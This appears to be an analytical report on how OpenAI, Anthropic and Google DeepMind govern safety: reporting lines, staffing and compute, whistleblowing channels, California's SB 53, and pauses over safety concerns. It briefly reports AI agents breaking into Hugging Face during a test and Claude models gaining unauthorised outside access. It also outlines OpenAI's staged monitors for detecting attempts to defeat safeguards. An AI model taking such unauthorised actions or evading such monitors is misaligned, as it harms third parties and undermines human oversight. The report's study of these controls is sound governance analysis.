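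Months before anyone proposes to release a model, researchers make many of the choices that determine how safe it is, such as which behaviour to reward in training and how to monitor the model while it works. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can ask for a better filter, but she will find it much harder to get the company to retrain the model. Chen's memo also said that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, according to aidatumpoint. If testers have only a few days before a launch, those who have followed the model since training began will probably find more problems than those who have just received it.

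But safety staff can be involved early without reporting to the head of research. A company could seat a safety engineer with the training team and give her access to its code and meetings, while a separate department decided her pay and promotion. Chen's argument is a reason to seat her with the team, but not a reason for the same executive to manage both her and the people whose work she checks.

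He could reply that a shared manager makes research leaders take safety seriously. If safety belongs to another department, a research executive may treat it as that department's problem and do as little as possible to pass its review. Glaese can't do that, because she is responsible for both. This works well if her superiors judge her on safety as strictly as on progress. If they care mainly about the next model, she can settle conflicts in favour of research before anyone outside her organisation hears of them.

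The argument for separation is that a reviewer should not answer to the person whose work she reviews. At the British bank Barings, for example, Nick Leeson ran both the Singapore trading desk and the office that settled its trades. He used the settlement office to hide his trading losses, and the bank collapsed in 1995. A milder version of this problem can occur even when a research leader is honest. She may think another round of tests would waste time, and nobody below her can order one. Critics of OpenAI's change argued that safety teams inside research have less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, which The Next Web presented as a counterweight to Chen's position.

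Reviewers outside the research department may know too little about the models they review, however. They need unreleased models, computing time and help from the researchers who understand how to draw out a model's full ability. A research department that regards them as outsiders can be slow to provide these, which would leave them dependent on its own account of the model. A separate team may also be easier to close, because the company can finish its next model without it. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team even though one of the team's leaders was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, which is a reason not to rely too much on either arrangement.

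The two arguments apply best to different jobs. People who build safeguards should work within research, where they can change a model while it is still in training, while people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough have more reason to report elsewhere. For example, OpenAI could leave the first group under Glaese and move the second to its chief compliance officer, with a written right to use the models and computing time it needs. This would slow work somewhat and probably duplicate some of it, but it would keep most of what Chen wants.

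Giving the testers their own executive would also change who settles disagreements. At present, if Jain's testers want another month and the researchers want to launch, Glaese or Chen can decide, and Altman may hear only the result unless the SAG takes up the matter. A separate executive could take the disagreement to Altman herself. He might still launch, but he would know that she objected, and the SSC could ask him why he went ahead.

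## How many staff and how much computing power go to safety

Safety teams can test only as much as their staff and computing power allow. None of the three companies appears to have published the share of its staff who work on safety. The available figures are team sizes, growth rates, a former employee's tally and a columnist's estimate, and each covers a different group of people.

### One company with five safety shares

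Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and someone adds up its safety staff one group at a time. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Group added to the count | Employees in the group | Running total | Share of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities | 90 | 90 | 3% |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | 45 | 135 | 4.5% |
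| Content moderation | 165 | 300 | 10% |
| Security | 210 | 510 | 17% |
| Policy | 60 | 570 | 19% |

A company could truthfully say that 19 percent of its staff work on safety while a critic puts the share at 3 percent, also truthfully, because they count different jobs as safety work. Interpretability research can expose a model that deceives its users, but it can also help engineers improve the product. Moderators catch customers who use the model for fraud but can do little about a model that escapes human control. A policy employee may write the company's safety rules or lobby against a safety law.

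The moderators count as safety staff because their main work is to reduce harm from the company's models. Security engineers count if they protect models from theft, but not if they guard the payroll system. The share of safety staff would probably fall between 10 and 17 percent, depending mostly on how the security engineers divide their work.

Contractors also complicate the count. If the company paid an outside firm to moderate content, 165 people would leave its payroll and the broadest share would drop from 19 to about 14 percent, even though the same work continued. A count of job titles also misses part-time work. If 600 other engineers spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would do the work of 60 full-time employees. Such part-time work probably matters for the company-wide goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

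### Figures from the companies and their former staff

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), three members of the company's AGI safety and alignment team reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, almost doubling in less than two years. When a reader asked how big the team was, one of the three replied in the comments that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one drew the boundary. At those growth rates, the team would have started 2023 with roughly 16 to 26 people.

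That count covered AGI alignment and frontier safety but left out people who worked on present-day safety or on making models resist attacks. The team's members also didn't give a total headcount for Google DeepMind, so readers can't use their figures to calculate the share of staff working on safety. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, a later recruitment post, describes the same two areas of work under the same four leaders, but the company does not appear to have updated the team's headcount.

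The best-known count of OpenAI's safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) quotes his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms but did not give a different count.

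Kokotajlo's figure measures how many of one group had left OpenAI, not how many safety staff it employed. It doesn't include replacements, and Goldman noted that other employees worked on the safety of current models. Some who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Kokotajlo had already left, so he presumably learned of the later departures from former colleagues or public announcements. His starting figure is plausible, because Superalignment alone had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it in May, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

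Anthropic's only large staff number is for a temporary transfer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, before the July disclosures that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Some researchers also moved from training new models to safeguards and security, but Anthropic didn't say how many.

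Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). The 150 engineers would have been 7.5 percent of them, and probably a smaller share by April because the company was growing. This figure is not the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety, because it leaves out the permanent safety teams and includes engineers assigned to reliability, much of which is about keeping a service running.

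Anthropic's security team directed the effort to which the engineers were transferred, and that effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Somebody needed authority to set that priority, but the company's account doesn't establish whether the security team had a right to claim the engineers or whether executives agreed to lend them.

### Outside counts

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough estimate of safety staffing at the large AI companies. She argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) that spending on safety roles looked negligible beside the money going into more powerful models. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand account on a little-known website, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI,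 or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

Mentat also gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those numbers come from the same count, about 170 people remain for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), so it presumably had a little over 4,000 employees in March. Safety staff would have been just under 5 percent of them. To match that share, Anthropic would have needed nearly 100 of the remaining 170, but the estimate doesn't show whether it had that many.

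Olson's figures are too weak to rank the companies. She did not disclose her method, and Mentat points out that she did not define "safety role", which could mean alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, moderation or policy. Kokotajlo's count of 16 safety staff at OpenAI also cannot be compared with the figure of 200 from 19 months later, because he counted only people who worked on a future kind of AI.

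*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field had 604 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers in 2025, including those at nonprofits. An earlier version of the same model had predicted 484. Olson's count of 373 people at the four companies may include many jobs that the field-wide estimate leaves out. If all 373 did technical safety research, the four companies would employ more than half the field.

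In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke counted publications instead of using job titles. He collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 blog posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, then had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of Anthropic's publications about safety fell steadily through 2025, while OpenAI's and DeepMind's shares rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mainly on what it published around 2023.

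Readers pointed out that Finke hadn't searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts, and that all three companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret. A company's measured safety share could therefore fall because it published more about its products, even if its researchers' work hadn't changed. Finke accepted the first objection and planned a new version. His result gives reason to doubt that Anthropic's reputation reflects a larger share of safety work, but it doesn't establish that the share is small.

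The table collects the staff figures.

| Company | Date and source | Figure | Who counted as safety staff | Total employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2024, Shah and colleagues | 30 to 50 people, after growth of 39% and 37% | One team, excluding present-day safety | Not stated |
| OpenAI | May 2024, Kahn | About 25 | Superalignment at its closure | Not stated |
| OpenAI | August 2024, Kokotajlo in Goldman | About 16 left of about 30 | People working on the safety of future AI | Not stated |
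| OpenAI | March 2026, Olson's count in Mentat | About 200 | Full-time safety staff, undefined | A little over 4,000, inferred from hiring plans |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | March 2026, Olson's count in Mentat | About 373, or 3.4% | Full-time safety staff, undefined | More than 11,000 |
| Anthropic | August 2026, Anthropic | About 150, temporarily | Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | About 2,000 in February |

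### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

Safety researchers need computing power, or compute, as well as staff. A team testing whether a new training method makes a large model more honest has to train the model, which can take thousands of specialised chips. If the company refuses to provide the chips, hiring ten more researchers won't help much.

OpenAI made the clearest promise about computing power for safety. When it founded the Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) to dedicate, over four years, "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

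The pledge's wording left unclear when the compute would arrive and which teams would get it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the effort, so it could have argued that some of the compute was meant for them. The 20 percent applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and a total of 400 a year later, the pledge would still have been for 20 units, or 5 percent of the new total.

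Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to providing the promised amount. The team received a share of the ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and could ask for extra chips between reviews. Senior managers routinely refused those requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team still published research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

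In a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputed that it had reserved better hardware for profitable work.

The 1 to 2 percent may be a share of a different total than the pledged 20 percent. In the invented example, 1 to 2 percent of the later 400 units would be 4 to 8 units, or 20 to 40 percent of what OpenAI had promised. The team may therefore have received more of its promised compute than comparing 20 percent with 1 or 2 percent suggests. But Kahn's sources used the July 2023 total and still said the team got nothing close to a fifth of it. They spoke anonymously and several probably had grievances, but the two investigations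 agree, and OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that contradict them.

When Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, according to the New Yorker. OpenAI had made the commitment publicly, but Leike had no right to enforce it. Kahn's sources thought Ilya Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he stopped working at OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. One source said the problems had started before then, so even Sutskever's influence as a co-founder may not have been enough.

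### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI gave another 20 percent figure in August 2026, when it tightened its controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), it estimated that its new monitoring required computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce answers or actions, whether in reinforcement learning, tests or products.

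The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. Anything suspicious goes to larger automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model than Astra. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

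OpenAI's figure doesn't support Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine". If a company used 30 of its 100 units of compute for monitored inference, monitoring at 20 percent would take 6 units, or 6 percent of the company's compute. OpenAI's actual share could be higher or lower, because it hasn't said how much of its compute goes to monitored work, and it cautioned that the overhead varies substantially by workload.

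The Superalignment pledge promised compute for research on an unsolved problem. Monitoring is part of operating powerful models, so the compute it needs rises and falls with their use. Better engineering can also reduce it. If OpenAI built detectors that caught just as much with half the compute, the overhead would drop to 10 percent with no loss of safety. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two figures together or to treat the monitoring figure as a late fulfilment of the pledge.

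For safety staff, the monitoring requirement has one advantage over the pledge. Leike's team had to ask for chips every quarter, but researchers who start a covered training run must provide the compute for monitoring it as part of the run. A manager who wanted to save that compute would have to change or break the requirement, which is harder than turning down a request.

Anthropic also expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026 but did not publish the cost. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published the share of its compute that goes to safety.

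### Capacity without a right to stop work

Extra testers and computing power can give safety staff real authority, as knowing more than the boss does for a subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. A chief executive will find it harder to dismiss a concern if twenty testers have reproduced the failure than if two suspect it.

For this purpose, the number of safety staff often matters more than their share of the workforce. If OpenAI hired 4,000 salespeople and kept all its testers, its safety share would roughly halve, but the testers could examine the next model just as thoroughly. They would fall behind only if the company also released more models or sold them for riskier uses. The share is more informative when a company counts the same jobs as safety work every year, because a steady fall may then mean safety work isn't keeping up with the rest of the business.

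Having more staff or more computing power does not give a safety team the right to stop a release. A company that required one of its 30 safety staff to sign off before each launch would give them more formal authority than a company whose 300 safety staff could only make recommendations.

OpenAI's monitoring rules treat compute and authority separately. OpenAI uses the compute to detect suspicious activity. Under another rule, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives safety staff something close to a veto over a running task, though they share it with researchers and it doesn't cover releases. Doubling the compute for monitoring might produce more or better alerts, but it wouldn't expand that authority.

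## How a safety concern is raised and passed upward

An employee who can't stop a release may still be able to reach someone who can. Suppose a hospital technician believes that a scanner gives patients too much radiation, and her supervisor disagrees. An escalation route lets her take the matter past him. How much it helps depends on six things:

- who may use the route;
- who receives the report;
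- whether she can withhold her name;
- who must act on the report, and how soon;
- whether the hospital's board hears of it;
- what protects her from punishment.

One weak step can make a whole reporting process ineffective. For example, an anonymous hotline for reporting an unsafe scanner is little use if the messages go to the executive who bought it. It also matters whether anyone who receives the report can switch the scanner off.

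### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic must let its staff report possible breaches of the policy, either anonymously or by name. Staff must be able to choose who receives the report, and the options must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Version 2.2, from May 2025, described Anthropic's process as a way to notify the RSO anonymously.

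The second recipient is useful because a complaint about a release will often concern something the RSO agreed to. An executive outside the RSO's reporting line is harder to pressure into dropping the complaint. But the policy does not require this executive to be independent of research or of the chief executive, and the chief executive himself seems to qualify.

Anthropic must investigate each report promptly and document its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company rejected, so managers can't keep a complaint from the directors by calling it groundless. If Anthropic confirms a breach and judges that it involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. Other complaints can wait for the next quarterly update, so one filed the day after an update might not reach the directors for almost three months,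 and the model it concerns could be on sale by then.

A separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, gives more detail. Anthropic published it in December 2025, after The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), or AIWI, campaigned for the leading AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to AIWI, the document covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. It appears to be open to research partners and outside evaluation organisations as well as employees, and anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting system.

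Anthropic revised the document in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something counts as a violation before they accuse anyone.

The restriction to breaches matters more since the February 2026 rewrite of the RSP, which replaced some fixed requirements with judgements about risks and benefits. An employee who thinks a judgement was reckless may be unable to name a clause it broke, but may be able to use Anthropic's wider whistleblowing policy instead. Anthropic described that policy in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a collection of companies' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It said the policy covered credible safety concerns even if they involved no breach of a specific rule. It also said the policy was not public, so outsiders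 had to rely on its description.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called it the most comprehensive such policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI had evaluated the 2024 version and sent OpenAI its findings.

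OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, unless there are extenuating circumstances, to update the person who made it within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to investigators, who gather documents and interview those involved. The investigators then report to the appropriate manager and agree on the outcome with that manager. OpenAI may also notify its Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

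At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is a good-faith belief that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss such concerns with colleagues first, but staff can report them at any time to the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that Compliance manages.

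Compliance then consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it may leave the decision alone; otherwise, it may take the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for completing it. The company promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but does not promise to explain why it rejected her argument.

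Compliance can catch a decision based on incomplete evidence by asking who decided and what they knew, without having to redo the science. This is useful because safety researchers often disagree about how to interpret a test, and a compliance officer is rarely the best person to settle a scientific dispute. But it does little for an employee who believes that well-informed executives made a dangerous choice, because Compliance could agree that the executives knew everything she knew and close the matter.

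Compliance also decides whether the concern reaches the SSC, the body that can halt a release. In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI listed board members and board committees among those who could receive reports. The 2026 policy does not include directors in its examples of people to contact, and it mentions the SSC only as a body to which Compliance may send a safety concern. An employee could write to the committee's chair without breaking the policy, but the policy doesn't guarantee a reply.

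OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, summarised in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may detect an incident, along with automated monitoring, user complaints, and reports from regulators or the press. Staff first assess whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the appropriate teams. Response teams contain the damage if necessary and look for the cause. OpenAI checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

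This plan works well for an employee who discovers a model attacking a computer network, because response teams can act to contain the incident. It works less well for a disagreement about an upcoming release, because there may be no incident yet. The published summary does not specify who makes the final decision about an incident or when the SSC must be told.

### Google DeepMind's reliance on Google's channels

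AIWI complained that Google DeepMind hadn't published a whistleblowing policy. A few months later, when the Future of Life Institute asked for the policy, Google DeepMind named Google's Code of Conduct and said that several internal policies also applied. Both the complaint and the answer are reasonable, because the code is public but too general to show how the company handles a dispute about a dangerous model.

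Google DeepMind described its rules in survey answers, not in published rules that an employee could cite. By that account, they are at least as broad as its rivals' and cover credible safety concerns, breaches of the Frontier Safety Framework, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements to outsiders about what its models can do. Staff can report anonymously. The company also appears to have given the strongest answer on timing. It says it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that employees may go to the board or a regulator if it misses those deadlines.

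Google DeepMind appears to have published no reporting channel specific to its Frontier Safety Framework. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but its governance section does not describe the procedures or name anyone who carries them out. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called that section "thin". The framework requires a review of the company's compliance with it at least once a year, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think the company has not complied. An employee's complaint could supply those grounds, but employees have no stated right to demand a review.

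The table compares the routes under the companies' own rules, before any duties that the law adds.

| Part of the route | Anthropic, RSP breaches | OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Google DeepMind, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Staff, and apparently research partners and evaluation organisations | Employees, interns and others who provide services | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and research partners |
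| Who receives the report | The RSO or an executive outside the RSO's reporting line; a director too if it concerns the RSO | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | Several recipients, including legal, compliance and HR staff and board members |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who must act | Anthropic must investigate promptly | Compliance must review the concern, with no deadline | An internal function that can investigate senior managers, with an outcome within 90 days |
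| When the board hears | Every quarter, or promptly for a confirmed and material safety risk | If Compliance escalates the concern to the SSC | When the employee reports to a director or escalates after a missed deadline |
| Protection | Ban on retaliation | Ban on retaliation, with discipline for offenders | Ban on retaliation, with discipline for offenders |

All three companies told the institute that they had defined penalties for retaliation. None reported specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for employees who suffer it. Anonymity may also protect an employee less than it appears to. If only three people ran a test, their manager can probably guess which of them complained about it.

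### What California law adds

California's SB 53 also limits what the companies can do to employees who report dangers. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all subject to Californian and EU rules. California's stricter duties apply to companies that meet two tests, one for annual revenue and one for the computing power used to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both. But the duties depend on what a company has trained, whether or not that is public, and Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for the law.

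The law gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under its text, published by FindLaw, a company may not punish or silence these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and must report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

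The institute explains that a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The threshold could discourage a tester from reporting, because she may be able to show that a filter fails but not estimate how many people would die as a result.

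Reports of lawbreaking don't have to meet that threshold. California's general whistleblowing law protects any employee, covered or not, who reasonably believes the company broke a law and tells a government agency or someone inside the company with authority over the matter. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. An employee can therefore report a misleading safety document to the attorney general even if she can't prove the model could kill 50 people.

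Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must give monthly updates on its investigation and response to an employee who uses the channel. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This closes part of the gap in OpenAI's own policy. If Compliance decided not to send a concern to the SSC, OpenAI would still have to tell its directors within about three months, provided that the concern met the law's conditions. The release that worried the employee might already have happened by then.

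The institute noticed that a covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has *reasonable cause* to believe it. An employee who sincerely but unreasonably misread a test could therefore use the channel properly and still lack protection under this section of the law if the company discovered her identity.

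If the company punishes an employee, she can sue. She must first show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. These rules would matter in a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's dismissal, in which he blames his warnings and OpenAI cites a breach of trust. He would still have to show that his warnings met the law's conditions. A court can order temporary relief while a case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which the institute considers far too small to deter a large developer.

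SB 53 generally does not protect contractors or outside evaluation firms, so it leaves out many people who assess models. It also applies only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its safety researchers probably cannot rely on SB 53, though they may have rights under British law.

### Non-disparagement agreements

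A non-disparagement agreement, in which an employee promises not to criticise a company, can keep safety concerns from the public long after the employee has left. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign one, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When this became public in May 2024, the company apologised, dropped the practice and released most former employees from their agreements.

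VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists four requests that current and former employees of AI companies made in an open letter in June 2024. The employees asked companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, create a verifiable anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent organisations, and let employees criticise risks publicly if they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* web page dates the hotline to April 2024, about two months before the letter.

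In a July letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and required them to give up their right to federal whistleblower payments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* relayed the allegations from The Washington Post.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though on a smaller scale. Sam McCandlish, then its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements contained them. He said Anthropic had never tied them to shares employees had already earned, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

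Anthropic has since put a similar promise into the RSP. It will not impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause must allow the person to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The second condition matters because, if the clause were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

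OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had no non-disparagement clauses except in specific cases where the company and the employee had agreed not to criticise each other. It had confidentiality clauses that could limit public disclosure, with exceptions for internal reports and regulators. Google DeepMind also told the institute that its clauses limited only public disclosure.

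An employee who goes to a regulator is better protected than one who goes to a newspaper. OpenAI claimed in the survey to protect outside disclosures broadly, but the clause it cited covered only government agencies. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI promises to protect employees who report to agencies or legislators, even if they don't notify the company first. The policy's European appendix warns that the law may protect disclosures to the media only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

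### A disputed test result at each company

Suppose each company publicly reports that testers got past a model's weapons filters in 2 of 100 attempts. The evaluator who ran the tests counts 9, because she includes 7 attempts in which the model gave only part of a dangerous answer. Her manager left those out and thinks he was right to. A stronger model that relies on the same filters is due for release in three weeks.

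At Anthropic, the best time for the evaluator to object was while colleagues were still drafting the Risk Report. The trustees would then have received her objection with the approved report and could have asked for an outside review. Once the report is out, she has to use the noncompliance process, whose listed recipients do not include the trust.

She would then need to argue that the figure breaches the policy, in which Anthropic states that it *intends* Risk Reports to be candid and informative. Knowingly publishing a false figure would clearly conflict with that intention, but an honest disagreement about partial answers might not. She could first inquire informally, then report to the RSO, who can refuse to approve the new model. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most direct path to someone with a right to sign off.

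The RSO has already approved the report that contains the disputed figure. If the evaluator believes that the RSO knew the figure was wrong, her complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, and its recipients must include a board member. A single director can't block the release and would have to persuade the board to intervene. The process doesn't pause the launch during the investigation, so the model could go on sale before Anthropic reached a conclusion.

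At OpenAI, the evaluator's wording could determine which procedure applies. If she alleges that her manager deliberately misreported the result in breach of company policy, she is reporting misconduct, and investigators can examine the test records, though the 30-day update might arrive after the launch. If she argues instead that he used a poor method, she is raising an AI safety concern, and Compliance will ask whether the decision-makers had enough information.

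Her best argument would then be that the SAG and the chief executive never saw the seven partial answers. Compliance would have good reason to pass that on, but it might treat a general complaint about weak filters as something executives had already considered. The SAG could recommend a delay, and either the chief executive or the SSC could stop the release. But if Compliance concluded that the right people already knew about the partial answers, she could take her concern further inside the company only by appealing directly to an executive or director.

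At Google DeepMind, she would use Google's general channels. The company says these channels cover misleading statements about its models, so her complaint should qualify. Even if Google keeps to the timetable it reported, it could take 90 days to reach an outcome, more than two months after the planned launch. She can't speed this up by invoking the Frontier Safety Framework, because it has no published procedure for sending a complaint from Google's compliance staff to whoever judges the model's safety case. Version 3.1 of the framework still refers to an "appropriate governance function" for some deployment decisions without naming it. Someone at Google can certainly stop the release, but she has no published way to make sure her report reaches that person.

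If she works under a Californian contract at any of the three, she could also tell the attorney general that the published figure is materially misleading. The law would protect her from retaliation if her belief was reasonable, even if it later proved wrong. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty if the statement broke the law. That might persuade the company to correct the figure or postpone the launch, but SB 53 does not require it to delay the launch while the state considers her complaint.

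## What happened when safety concerns delayed or stopped work

A written right over a model matters most when using it would set the company back, for example by missing a launch or losing several weeks of training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all faced such decisions since 2024. To connect each decision to the companies' rules, this section identifies who raised the concern, who decided, which written right that person used, and what the company lost as a result.

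The person who announces a decision may not have made it. A head of safety who explains why a model is late may have ordered the delay, recommended it or only agreed to speak for the company.

### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for severe risks into about a week to meet the planned launch date. Some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the test results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

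In this case, safety staff raised the concern, but OpenAI's leadership kept the launch date. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the SAG make recommendations but left the final decision to leadership, as the 2025 version does. The testing team had no right to more time. The concern's only effect on OpenAI was some bad publicity later.

GPT-4o's test results were not bad enough to block its release under the framework. A tester who wanted two more weeks would therefore have been asking for better evidence, and the framework set no minimum testing time. A request like that is harder to enforce than a danger threshold, because an executive can agree that testing matters and still think a week is enough.

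### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, one of two events that led the company to stop some of its work that summer. OpenAI paused work on its research clusters in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the remaining tasks one by one before allowing them to resume.

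In the second case, internal evaluations of Astra and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude on 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

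OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

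Astra's testers supplied the evidence, but OpenAI did not disclose who proposed or decided on a pause. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities outpaced its work on safety and alignment. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the changes to reporters. Under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision would have belonged to Altman or someone he designated, but neither man's statement shows how the company reached it.

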